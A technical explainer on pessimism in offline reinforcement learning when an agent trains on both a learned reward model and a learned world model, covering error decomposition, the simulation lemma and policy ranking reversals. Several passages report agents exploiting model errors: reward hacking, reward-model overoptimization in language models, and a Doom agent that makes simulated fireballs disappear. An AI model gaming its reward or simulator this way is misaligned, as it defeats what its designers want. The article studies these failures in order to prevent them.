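# Pessimism when both the reward model and the world model are uncertain

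## Background: training a policy on a learned reward and a learned simulator

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns which actions bring the most reward. In the textbook case, the agent practises in the real environment, which also supplies the reward. Many applications allow neither. A hospital cannot let software experiment on patients, and nobody has a formula for how well a robot folded a shirt. Engineers can instead fit two models to recorded data. A *world model* predicts the next state of the environment from the current state and action, so it can serve as a simulator. A *reward model* scores states, actions or whole trajectories, usually based on human judgements. The agent then practises inside the world model, and the reward model scores the results.

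Because data are limited, both models are wrong in places. Training makes this worse because it searches for the behaviour with the highest score, and so tends to select behaviour that the models overrate. *Pessimism* means choosing behaviour by a cautious estimate of its value, one meant to lie below the true value. The basic argument for pessimism concerns a single uncertain quantity, but an agent that trains on two learned models faces two, and their errors can interact.

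### States, visits and value

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule $P(s'\mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function $r(s,a)$. It also has either a horizon $H$, the number of steps in an episode, or a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A *policy* $\pi$ picks an action in each state, possibly at random.

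The *visit distribution* $d_h^\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that the policy finds itself in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$. The value of a policy is the reward summed over these visits:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{s,a} d_h^\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a).$$

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) reviews the theory in the discounted version, where one visit distribution averages over all time steps with weights that shrink by a factor of $\gamma$ each step. The value is the average reward under that distribution, divided by $1-\gamma$.

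In the formula, transitions affect the value only through the visits, and the reward function determines how much each visit is worth. Suppose a cleaning robot gets a reward of 1 for each step on which it moves and 0 for each step on which it is stuck, and its policy moves it on 8 steps out of 10 on average. The policy's value is 8. A world model that predicts 9 moving steps gives a value of 9. A reward model that gives half a point for each stuck step also gives 9, even with the correct visits, so we can't tell from the estimate alone which model caused the error.

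### Fitting the two models

The data for a world model are recorded transitions: a state, the action someone took there, and the state that followed. Maximum-likelihood fitting picks, from a class of candidate models, the one that assigns the highest probability to what actually happened:

$$\hat T=\arg\max_{T}\sum_{(s,a,s')}\log T(s'\mid s,a).$$

With only a few states, this amounts to counting. If a push opened the door in 18 of 20 recorded attempts, the fitted probability is 0.9. For camera images or joint angles, engineers use neural networks that output a predicted next state and a variance. *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the common method, which is to train several such networks as an ensemble and then run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on synthetic trajectories, called *imagined rollouts*,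 that the ensemble generates from recorded starting states. A high likelihood is evidence that the model is accurate on transitions like those in the dataset, but not on states the dataset lacks, which the policy may reach during training.

Reward models need a different kind of data, because people find it hard to put a number on a trajectory and much easier to say which of two they prefer. The standard link between such choices and a numerical reward is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If $R(\tau)$ is the total reward of trajectory $\tau$, the probability that a person prefers $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ is

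$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\frac{e^{R(\tau_1)}}{e^{R(\tau_1)}+e^{R(\tau_2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(\tau_1)-R(\tau_2))}}.$$

If the two options have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A reward gap of 1 raises the better option's chance to about 73%, and a gap of 3 raises it to about 95%. Fitting again uses maximum likelihood, which selects the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, this is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two options' features.

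Preferences carry less information than recorded rewards in two ways. First, they identify only differences in reward, because adding the same constant to every trajectory's score leaves the preference probabilities unchanged. Second, each preference compares the total rewards of two trajectories, so the contribution of individual steps has to be estimated from many comparisons.

### No second chances, and two unequal datasets

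In the *offline setting*, the learner has a fixed dataset and no further contact with the environment. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of intensive care, where a badly timed or badly dosed treatment can kill. An online learner that overrates an action will try it, get a poor result and add that result to its data. An offline learner cannot correct itself this way, which *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) identifies as the main difference between offline and online use of a learned model.

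The two models also tend to be trained on different data. Pace and colleagues fit their world model to unlabelled trajectories and their reward model to a separate set of preferences, which a human expert supplies on request. Preference datasets are smaller because each preference takes a person's time, while robots and hospitals log transitions during normal operation. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) use a large reward-free dataset and 2,000 preference pairs, the usual number in benchmarks.

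Reward models overfit when labels are this scarce. On two simulated walking tasks, Yang and colleagues plotted a Bradley-Terry model's rewards against the true ones and found the predictions bunched towards the middle of the range. Policies trained on the learned rewards earned substantially less than policies trained by the same method on the true rewards. Yang and colleagues advocate a rival method that skips the reward model, and a script generated the preferences in this test, so the gap may be a different size with human labels. Their method lost only about 10% of its performance when they cut the number of labelled pairs from 2,000 to 200.

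### Why reward error gets little attention

Most offline research assumes that the dataset records a reward at every step, so the reward is one more quantity to predict. *DARA* (2022), a method for combining data from environments with different dynamics, takes the reward function as known when describing the model-based approach. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) treats the reward as unknown but includes it with the dynamics in a single learned model, denoted by one symbol. This simplification is reasonable because every recorded transition includes a reward, so data on the reward and the dynamics are scarce in the same places, and because a single number is usually easier to predict than an entire next state.

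The simplification fails once the reward has to be inferred. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculated how much more data a learner needs when it has one numerical label per trajectory instead of one per step. When coverage is good, it needs on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, where $H$ is the number of steps per episode. The corresponding lower bound with per-step rewards is of order $H^3/\varepsilon^2$, which is smaller by a factor of 100 for an episode of 100 steps.

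The hard case behind this result is a chain with one state per step, two actions and deterministic transitions, and the data cover the best policy well. The difficulty comes almost entirely from the reward, so a perfect world model would not help. Ren and Xie show that the leading dependence on the horizon is the same with pairwise preferences, up to constants that depend on the preference model.

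Their result assumes that the total reward is the sum of per-step rewards. If a trajectory counts as a success only when every step succeeds, the number of trajectories needed can grow as $2^H$, again with deterministic transitions and good coverage. By their bound, a 30-step task can require more than 268 million trajectories to bring the expected loss below one eighth of the maximum. These are worst cases, and practical tasks usually have more structure, but they show that we can't assume the reward model is the easier part to learn.

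### The argument for pessimism

The simplest example is a multi-armed bandit, which has one state and one step. Suppose there are eleven actions, and each trial returns the action's true mean plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. One action has a true mean of 0.5, and the dataset contains 10,000 trials of it. The other ten have a true mean of 0 and one trial each. The average for the good action will be very close to 0.5. Each of the others has a 31% chance of a result above 0.5, so a learner that picks the action with the highest average has about a 97% chance of picking one whose true mean is 0.

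The damage occurs because the learner chooses an action using the same data that contain the error, even though each individual estimate is unbiased. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this "spurious correlation" and identify it as the part of the loss that pessimism can remove. If the learner in the example subtracts three standard errors from each average, this lowers the good action's average by 0.03 and each of the others by 3. The chance of a wrong choice then falls from 97% to about 0.3%.

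The general argument is short. Let $\hat J(\pi)$ be an ordinary estimate of a policy's value, let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that maximises it, and let $\pi_c$ be any policy one would like to match. Then

$$J(\pi_c)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\big[J(\pi_c)-\hat J(\pi_c)\big]+\big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The last bracket is the amount by which the estimate overrates the chosen policy, and optimisation pushes it up. Now replace $\hat J$ with a cautious estimate $L$ that satisfies $L(\pi)\le J(\pi)$ for every candidate policy, and let $\hat\pi$ maximise $L$:

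$$J(\pi_c)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi_c)-L(\hat\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi_c)-L(\pi_c).$$

The first inequality holds because $L$ does not overestimate the value of $\hat\pi$. The second holds because $\hat\pi$ has the highest $L$ of all candidates, including $\pi_c$. The remaining term is the amount by which the cautious estimate underestimates the value of $\pi_c$, so the bound does not depend on errors about any other policy. Jiang and Xie stress that $\pi_c$ need not be optimal. If the data contain little information about the best policy, the guarantee still holds against a good policy that the data describe well.

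The guarantee requires $L$ to be a lower estimate of $J$ for the policy that the optimisation chooses. Nobody knows that policy in advance, so in practice $L$ has to be a lower estimate for all candidate policies at once. An extremely low $L$ would meet this condition trivially, but it would make the guarantee worthless because $L(\pi_c)$ would lie far below $J(\pi_c)$. The technical challenge is to find an estimate that never exceeds $J$ but stays close to it where the data are good.

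Jin and colleagues do this step by step for a full decision process. Their algorithm works backwards from the final step. For each state and action it estimates the immediate reward plus the value of what follows, then subtracts a penalty $\Gamma_h(s,a)$. If the penalty is at least as large as the estimation error at every state, action and step, the loss satisfies

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big],$$

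where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy and the expectation runs over the states and actions that $\pi^*$ visits in the real environment. The factor 2 arises because the raw estimate may already be too low by $\Gamma_h$ before the algorithm subtracts $\Gamma_h$ again. When states and actions are few enough to count, the penalty shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of times the pair appears in the data.

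Jin and colleagues also prove that, for linear decision processes, where transitions and rewards are linear in known features, no algorithm can improve on this by more than factors of the feature dimension and the horizon. Their single penalty covers the errors in both the reward and the next state, which suits data where rewards and next states come from the same records.

### Coverage

The guarantee explains why *coverage* is the central notion in offline theory. Data cover a policy when they contain enough of the states and actions that the policy visits for the uncertainty along its path to be small. The basic measure is a concentrability coefficient, the largest ratio between how often the policy visits a state-action pair and how often the pair occurs in the data:

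$$C_\pi=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^{\text{data}}(s,a)}.$$

If a policy spends 20% of its time in a situation that makes up 2% of the data, the coefficient $C_\pi$ is at least 10. If the policy visits a situation that is missing from the data, the coefficient is infinite. The bounds in Jiang and Xie's review scale as $\sqrt{C_\pi/n}$ for $n$ records, so a coefficient ten times as large requires ten times as much data to keep the same bound.

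Without pessimism, the corresponding bound contains the largest coefficient among all candidate policies, which can make the bound useless. In a branching tree where every sequence of actions leads somewhere new, this maximum is at least the number of paths, whatever the dataset. With two actions and 20 steps, that is over a million. Pessimism replaces the maximum with the coefficient of the comparison policy alone. *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (Uehara and Sun, 2021) proves such a guarantee for learned dynamics if the class of candidate models contains the true dynamics and the data cover the comparison policy.

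The density ratio is often stricter than necessary. Pace and colleagues use a version that compares the error of candidate world models along the optimal policy's path with their error on the recorded data. A policy can then count as covered even if it passes through unrecorded states, as long as models that fit the data also predict well in those states.

Preference data needs its own measure of coverage. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define one based on how well the recorded comparisons determine the difference in reward between the target policy and a reference. They also prove lower bounds that separate this setting from the one with recorded rewards. A dataset can therefore cover a policy for the world model but not for the reward model. For example, thousands of logged trajectories may pass through the states the policy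 visits, while the few labelled pairs compare other behaviour.

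## How errors in the two models combine

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to dodge fireballs inside a learned simulator of the video game Doom. The agent found movements that made the simulated fireballs disappear, which cannot happen in the real game. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) optimised language models against a learned reward and found that the true quality of the answers first rose and then fell, while the learned score kept rising.

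Wrong dynamics caused the first failure and a wrong reward caused the second. An agent that trains on a learned reward model and a learned world model can fail in either way. It can also suffer a further error that occurs only where both models are wrong.

### An exact formula for the error

Take a single policy. Let $d$ be its visit distribution under the true dynamics, added up over the steps of an episode, and let $d'$ be the same quantity under the learned dynamics. Let $r$ be the true reward and $r'$ the learned one. The true value is $J=\sum d\,r$ and the estimate is $J'=\sum d'\,r'$, where both sums run over all states and actions. Writing $d'$ as $d+(d'-d)$ and $r'$ as $r+(r'-r)$ and multiplying out gives

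$$J'-J=\sum d\,(r'-r)\;+\;\sum (d'-d)\,r\;+\;\sum (d'-d)(r'-r).$$

This is plain algebra, so it holds for errors of any size.

The first term is the reward model's error on the states and actions that the policy actually visits. It would be the whole error if the world model were perfect. The second term is the world model's error in how often the policy visits each state and action, weighted by the true reward. It would be the whole error if the reward model were perfect. The third is the *interaction term*. A state and action contribute to it only if the world model gets their visit frequency wrong and the reward model gets their reward wrong. The contribution is positive when the world model overestimates visits to a state that the reward model overrates, or underestimates visits to a state that the reward model underrates.

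Published derivations usually have only two terms, one for reward error and one for dynamics error, and include the interaction in one of them. Talvitie (2018), in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, measures reward error on real visits and evaluates the wrong visits using the learned reward, which puts the interaction in the dynamics term. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, measure reward error on imagined states, which puts it in the reward term. Both splits are correct, but using the second requires knowing how wrong the reward model is on states that may exist only in the simulator.

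### A worked example

Suppose an agent chooses between a safe action worth 0.6 and a risky one. In reality, the risky action leads to state X with probability 0.1 and to state Y otherwise. X has a reward of 0 and Y a reward of 0.5, so the risky action is worth $0.9\times 0.5=0.45$, and the agent should choose the safe action.

Each learned model contains one mistake. The reward model gives X a score of 1 instead of 0, and the world model gives X a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.1. Both models are right about the safe action.

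| Reward used | Dynamics used | Estimated value of the risky action | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.45 | Safe |
| Learned | True | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 | Safe |
| True | Learned | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | Safe |
| Learned | Learned | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 | Risky |

The estimate with both learned models is too high by 0.30. The reward term is $0.1\times 1=+0.10$. The dynamics term is $0.4\times 0-0.4\times 0.5=-0.20$, because the simulator moves 0.4 of the probability from a state worth 0.5 to X, which is worth 0. The interaction term is $0.4\times 1=+0.40$, because the reward model overestimates the reward of X by 1 and the simulator overestimates its probability by 0.4. The agent picks the risky action and loses 0.15.

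Testing the two models separately would not reveal the problem. The learned reward leads to the right choice when paired with the true dynamics, and so does the learned simulator when paired with the true reward. The simulator's error even looks harmless on its own, because it makes the risky action seem worse than it is. The error doesn't have to be large. If the simulator assigns X a probability of $p$, the estimate with the learned reward is $0.5+0.5p$, which exceeds 0.6 once $p$ exceeds 0.2, twice the true probability.

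The interaction can also be negative. A simulator that never predicts X would give the risky action a value of 0.5, and the three terms would be +0.10, +0.05 and −0.10. The world model's error completely hides the reward model's error, because the agent never reaches X in simulation.

### Small on average, large where the optimiser goes

When both errors are small, the interaction term is much smaller than the other two because it is a product of two small numbers. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the reward model is off by at most 0.05 anywhere, and the true and learned visit distributions for a single step differ by 0.1 in total absolute difference. Then the first two terms can each reach 0.05 per step, while the interaction term can reach only 0.005. It is reasonable to ignore the interaction term when estimating the value of one fixed policy with two good models.

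Optimisation weakens this argument. Engineers usually know only that the errors are small on average over recorded data, and the optimiser can pick a policy that goes elsewhere. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) gives an example in which one route leads to a reward of 1 on every step and another leads to a region where all rewards are negative. The policy that collected the data almost never entered the bad region, so mistakes there barely change the training losses. The learned model assigns a reward of 20 to one state in that region, so the policy that is best in the model goes to that state.

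The two models' errors are also unlikely to be independent when both learn from the same records, because both then have little data on the same situations.

The world model also determines which reward errors matter. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves in a simplified setting that a wrong reward for an output the starting policy almost never produces has almost no effect on training. Some reward errors even help, such as a low score for a mediocre answer that would otherwise hold up progress. But a wrong world model can make a rare outcome common, as it did with X, and an error in that outcome's reward can then affect training.

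Even with only one source of error, optimization can strongly favor policies that exploit it. Ha and Schmidhuber trained their world model on 10,000 episodes of random play. The agent's score was the number of steps it survived, up to 2,100, and the world model predicted whether the agent had died, so there was no separate reward model. A temperature setting controlled how random the world model's predictions were. At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters never fired, and the agent averaged 2,086 steps in the world model but only 193 in the real game, compared with 210 for a policy that pressed buttons at random.

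Raising the temperature to 1.15 cut the simulated score to 918 and raised the real score to 1,092, because a less predictable simulator is harder to exploit. At 1.30 the real score fell to 753. Ha and Schmidhuber treat the temperature as a parameter to tune, but finding the right setting required tests in the real game, which an offline learner cannot run.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments the dynamics were not in doubt. When a language model writes, the next state is the text so far plus the next word, so $d'$ equals $d$ and only the first term of the formula remains. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judges and defined the true, or "gold", reward. Smaller reward models learned from its comparisons. One of the two optimisation methods was best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest learned score. The gold reward followed the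 curve

$$R(x)=x(\alpha-\beta x),$$

where $x$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimised policy has moved from the original one, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. The curve peaks at $x=\alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$ and then confirmed it with a run up to $n=60{,}000$.

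Random noise in the reward model would not by itself produce such a fall. If the learned reward were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high learned reward would still raise the true reward on average, though by less than the learned reward rises. The fall therefore suggests that the errors have a different structure, such as being large on unusual answers. Timor and colleagues similarly find that, for a basic policy-gradient method, zero-mean noise in the reward makes training less steady but does not change its average direction. Systematic error does change that direction, and averaging over more rollouts does not correct it.

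More preference data postpones the problem, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the optimiser may use. Ignoring constants, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the ceiling set by the data by only about 12%. They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter model as judge and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation. By this law, the permitted KL divergence should grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. Beyond that point, further optimisation risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

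### The simulation lemma

The formula above is exact, but nobody can evaluate it without knowing the true dynamics and the true reward. The *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, replaces it with an upper bound based on one-step errors. Suppose again that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let $\epsilon_R$ be the largest error of the reward model in any state, and let $\epsilon_T$ be the largest total absolute difference between the true and learned next-state probabilities. In the form that Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give, the value error of any policy satisfies

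$$|J'-J|\;\le\;\frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the *effective horizon*, roughly the number of future steps that count. It is 10 for $\gamma=0.9$ and 100 for $\gamma=0.99$. The reward error enters once per step, so its contribution grows in proportion to the horizon. The contribution of the dynamics error grows with the square of the horizon, because a wrong transition can occur at any step and each one can distort the rewards of all the steps that follow it, up to a full horizon's worth. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) describes the same asymmetry by noting that value is linear in the reward function but nonlinear in the transition probabilities.

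With $\epsilon_R=\epsilon_T=0.02$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the reward part of the bound is 0.2 and the dynamics part is 0.9, while the largest possible value is 10. At $\gamma=0.99$, the two parts are 2 and 99, and the largest possible value is 100. The bound is then useless because its total, 101, exceeds the largest possible value, and almost all of it comes from the dynamics.

Lobel and Parr show that the lemma overcounts over long horizons. Its usual proof lets the simulator misplace the same share of probability at every step without limit, until the total exceeds everything there was to misplace. Tracking the part that remains correct instead gives

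$$|J'-J|\;\le\;\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)+\gamma\,\epsilon_T/2}\left(\epsilon_R+\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)}\right).$$

In the example with $\gamma=0.99$, this lowers the bound from 101 to about 51. The new bound cannot be improved, because a pair of processes reaches it exactly. In the true process, the agent stays forever in a state with a reward of 1. In the learned process, that state gives a reward of $1-\epsilon_R$, and at each step the agent moves with probability $\epsilon_T/2$ to a state with zero reward and stays there.

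For small errors the two bounds agree, so the squared horizon is not an artefact of the proof. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvements have to come from training the simulator differently, because a tighter analysis would gain little. Lobel and Parr also show that the policy that is best in the learned models loses at most twice the bound compared with the truly best policy. The factor is two because the models may overestimate the value of the policy they favour and also underestimate the value of the truly best one.

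Errors can do less damage in physical systems than in this worst case. Timor and colleagues assume deterministic dynamics in which small differences between states lead to small differences later. If the gap between a real and an imagined trajectory would shrink at each step without new errors, the dynamics part of their bound grows only in proportion to the effective horizon. The bound held in all 525 artificial test cases they checked, but in the median case it was about 65 times the actual error, so it is more useful for showing which quantities matter than for predicting losses.

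None of these bounds contains a product of the two errors, although the errors interact in the worked example. This is because $\epsilon_R$ is the reward model's largest error in *any* state, including states that only the simulator produces, so the reward part of the bound is the same wherever the simulator sends the policy. In the worked example, the largest reward error is 1, the entire range of the reward, so the bound allows any value even though the reward model is wrong about only one state.

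This also limits a conclusion that *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) draws from the lemma, that reward error is not severe compared with dynamics error. The conclusion holds for equal one-step errors over a long horizon, but the reward model's error may still be large in the states the policy visits in simulation.

There is some evidence that rewards are easier to learn than dynamics. In an artificial control task, Timor and colleagues found that ten times as much data cut the reward model's squared error by about 89% and the world model's by only 22%. But the reward data were numerical scores for single steps, not preferences, and the test transitions came from the real environment. In their linear test systems, the two errors fell at nearly the same rate, so the large gap does not always appear.

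### Rewards for states that cannot occur

A reward model usually learns from labels that people attach to real behaviour. A world model, however, can generate unrealistic states that never appear in recorded data. A simulated hand may pass partway through a cup, or an object may be missing. The reward model still returns a number for such a state, but nothing in its training constrains that number. Accuracy on held-out labels doesn't reveal the problem, because those labels also concern real states.

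It isn't clear what the correct reward would be for an impossible state. The real visit frequency $d$ is zero, so the state contributes nothing to the first term of the formula. Whatever true reward one assumes, the state's contributions to the second and third terms add up to $d'r'$, which is how often the simulator produces the state times the reward that the reward model returns.

Talvitie studied this with a small video game called Shooter. A spaceship fires at three targets, earns 20 points for a bullseye and 10 for any other hit, and loses 1 for each shot. The world model predicted each pixel from a patch of the previous image. The patch was too small to show both the target and the bullet beneath it, so the simulated explosions had shapes that never appear in the game.

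A reward function written from the game's rules awards points only for proper explosions. Planning with this perfect reward function failed because the world model produced garbled explosions, so hitting a target appeared to earn nothing. A reward model trained on real screens also did poorly. Talvitie then ran the game and the world model side by side with the same actions, and labelled each imagined screen with the points the real game awarded at that step. The agent did about as well as one that planned with a perfect simulator when it used a reward model trained on these pairs and a world model also trained to handle its own earlier errors.

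Talvitie also proves a bound that explains the result. In deterministic environments, when a rollout's actions do not depend on the current state, the value error is at most the discounted sum of the gaps between the real and imagined rewards at each step. The bound has no separate term for wrong dynamics, so an imagined state can be quite wrong without adding to the value error if its reward is right. In the three-term formula, the interaction term then cancels the dynamics term.

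Such cancellation requires deliberate training. In the unmodified game, a reward model trained only on real screens did beat the perfect one when paired with a slightly inaccurate simulator, but Talvitie calls this coincidental. The method also needs real rewards for the same actions the simulator plays out. An offline learner has these only for action sequences that were recorded with their rewards.

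Current systems still train the reward model on real data and apply it to imagined states. *Dream to Remember* (2026), a method for adapting robot policies, trains one success classifier per task on recorded demonstrations. States after the task is complete are positive examples, and a sample of the other states are negative ones. The classifier is then fixed, and each imagined step it labels a success earns a reward of 1. A rollout ends early once the classifier's confidence exceeds 0.90, so the policy cannot keep collecting reward after finishing. This limits the reward from a false success but does not prevent false successes. The researchers trained no reward model for a second world model, because they judged that world model too inaccurate for optimising a policy.

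Labelling imagined behaviour would fill the gap in the reward model's data, but the labels can introduce new errors. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of a maze in which one simulated path reaches the goal in 7 steps and another reaches it in 3 by passing through a wall. A person asked which path does the task better may well choose the shorter one. The reward model then learns to give a high score to behaviour that the simulator gets wrong.

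## When a wrong model reverses the ranking of policies

Training compares policies, so an error in a policy's estimated value does harm only if it changes the result of a comparison. If the two learned models overrate every policy by 5 points, training still picks the right one. Let $J$ be the true value and $J'$ the estimate, and take two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$. Then

$$[J'(\pi')-J'(\pi)]-[J(\pi')-J(\pi)]=[J'(\pi')-J(\pi')]-[J'(\pi)-J(\pi)].$$

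The right-hand side is the difference between the two policies' errors. If $\pi$ is truly better, the estimate ranks $\pi'$ above it exactly when that difference exceeds the true gap. In the earlier example, the models overrated the risky action by 0.30 and valued the safe one correctly, while the true gap was only 0.15. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (Ariq and Ahmad, 2026) combines the reward and dynamics errors in one quantity and derives a bound in which error shared by the two policies can cancel.

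### Two definitions with the same form

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of reward functions *hackable* if there are two policies for which

$$J_1(\pi)>J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)<J_2(\pi').$$

Here $J_1$ and $J_2$ use the same dynamics and different rewards. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses the same two inequalities, but with the same reward and different dynamics, and calls the two transition models *exploitable* when the inequalities hold. A value function is *trivial* if it gives every policy the same value, and two are *equivalent* if they rank all policies the same way. A reversal is impossible if either value function is trivial or if the two are equivalent.

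Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where cleaning each room has a true value of 1. If the learned reward omits the kitchen, it doesn't reverse the ranking of any two choices of rooms. If it also omits the bedroom, cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the true values are 1 and 2.

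Omitting the kitchen from the learned reward is no longer harmless once the robot may act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, with probability 0.5, so its learned and true values are both 0.5. Another policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic with probability 0.4, so its learned value is 0.4 and its true value is 1.4. The learned reward ranks the first policy higher, even though the second has the higher true value.

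### Why almost any error produces a reversal

Skalse and colleagues prove that if a set of policies contains an *open subset*, any two non-trivial reward functions that are not equivalent rank some pair of policies in the set in opposite orders. Roughly, a set contains an open subset if it includes some policy that stays in the set however its action probabilities are slightly changed.

The proof relies on value being linear in the visit distribution. With fixed dynamics, each policy corresponds to a point in the space of visit distributions, and a reward function assigns a fixed weight to each coordinate. Two reward functions that rank policies differently point in different directions in that space, so some small change in visits raises value under one and lowers it under the other.

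This argument fails when the transition model is wrong. The same policy then has two visit distributions, one under each transition model, so there is no common space in which both values are linear. Both models share the policy's action probabilities, but value is a ratio of polynomials in those probabilities, because an early action changes how often the policy faces later choices.

The difficulty would disappear if the agent could toss a coin at the start to choose between two policies and remember the result. The value of such a mixture is a weighted average of the two policies' values under any dynamics, so the simple proof still works. But the usual policy depends only on the current state, so it can't use the result of an earlier toss. In a hallway, an agent that tosses a coin once and keeps walking left or right behaves quite differently from one that tosses again at every step.

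The proof in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore compares gradients. If a policy is a point on a sheet of paper, the gradients are two arrows starting from it. One points in the direction that increases the true value fastest, and the other in the direction that increases the estimated value fastest. A small step raises a value if it makes an angle of less than 90° with that value's arrow, and lowers it if the angle is greater. Whenever the arrows point in different directions, some steps raise one value and lower the other. Taking such a step from the original point, or an equally small step in the opposite direction, gives two policies that the two value functions rank in opposite order. If the arrows are 18° apart, a tenth of all directions on the sheet raise one value and lower the other.

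In the remaining case, the arrows point the same way at every policy in the open subset, though their lengths may differ. Because both value functions are ratios of polynomials, this agreement extends to all policies that give every action some probability. Any two of these policies with the same true value are connected by a path along which the true value stays constant. The path is always perpendicular to the true value's arrow, and therefore to the estimate's arrow, so the estimate stays constant too. The estimate therefore depends only on the true value and rises with it, so the two rankings are identical. Any two value functions that are neither trivial nor equivalent must therefore rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders.

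By the theorem, reversals occur even among near-optimal policies, not only among bad ones that training would discard. This is because the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best one contains an open subset. A slight change to a policy's action probabilities changes its value only slightly, so a policy well inside the margin stays inside. Reversals also occur among nearly deterministic policies, since that set contains an open subset too.

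Each of the paper's corollaries covers either a wrong reward or wrong dynamics, but not both. The theorem itself is stated for any two value functions, and its proof works if each has its own reward and dynamics. We can reasonably infer that the theorem also covers an agent whose reward model and world model are both wrong.

When both models are wrong, their errors can cancel, which falls under the exception for equivalent value functions. Suppose action $a$ leads to state X, worth 1, and action $b$ leads to state Y, worth 0. A world model that swaps the destinations reverses the ranking of the actions, and so does a reward model that swaps the rewards. With both errors, the ranking is correct. This could happen if someone had switched the labels X and Y throughout the data. Correcting only one model would then make the agent choose $b$, the worse action.

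### Finite sets, and what wrong dynamics cannot do

A wrong reward can reverse the ranking of two policies whenever wrong dynamics can. Suppose $\pi$ is truly better than $\pi'$ but worse under the learned dynamics. If we keep the true dynamics and set the reward for each state and action to how often $\pi'$ visits it minus how often $\pi$ does, then $\pi'$ beats $\pi$ by the squared distance between their visit counts. This distance is positive because two policies with different true returns must have different visit counts.

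A wrong reward model can reverse some rankings that no wrong world model can. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes a task with two states and two actions, where one action in each state earns 1 and the other earns 0. One policy always takes the rewarded action, another never does, and a third does so in only one of the states. The first policy ranks highest and the second lowest whatever the dynamics, so no world model can reverse the ranking, but changing the sign of the reward does.

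This example also shows how the two problems differ when there are finitely many policies, as when engineers choose among saved versions of a policy. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any true reward and nearly any finite set of policies, some other non-trivial reward ranks the policies differently without reversing a pair. Their proof changes the reward gradually and stops when two policies tie, just before they swap places. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from the original statement, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. There is no matching guarantee for dynamics, because in the two-state task every transition model gives the same ranking. Nobody has found a simple condition that identifies which wrong dynamics are safe on a given finite set.

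A wrong model can still rank a few fixed policies fairly well. *PrimeSim* (2026), a learned simulator for robots, ranked eight policies with true success rates from 29.3% to 85.0% in the same order as the benchmark's own simulator. A comparison model swapped several of them and underrated the three best by 12 to 18 percentage points. Ariq and Ahmad compared 45 policies on each of two simulated movement tasks. Their Kendall rank correlations of 0.962 and 0.800 mean that about 2% and 10% of the 990 pairs were in the wrong order.

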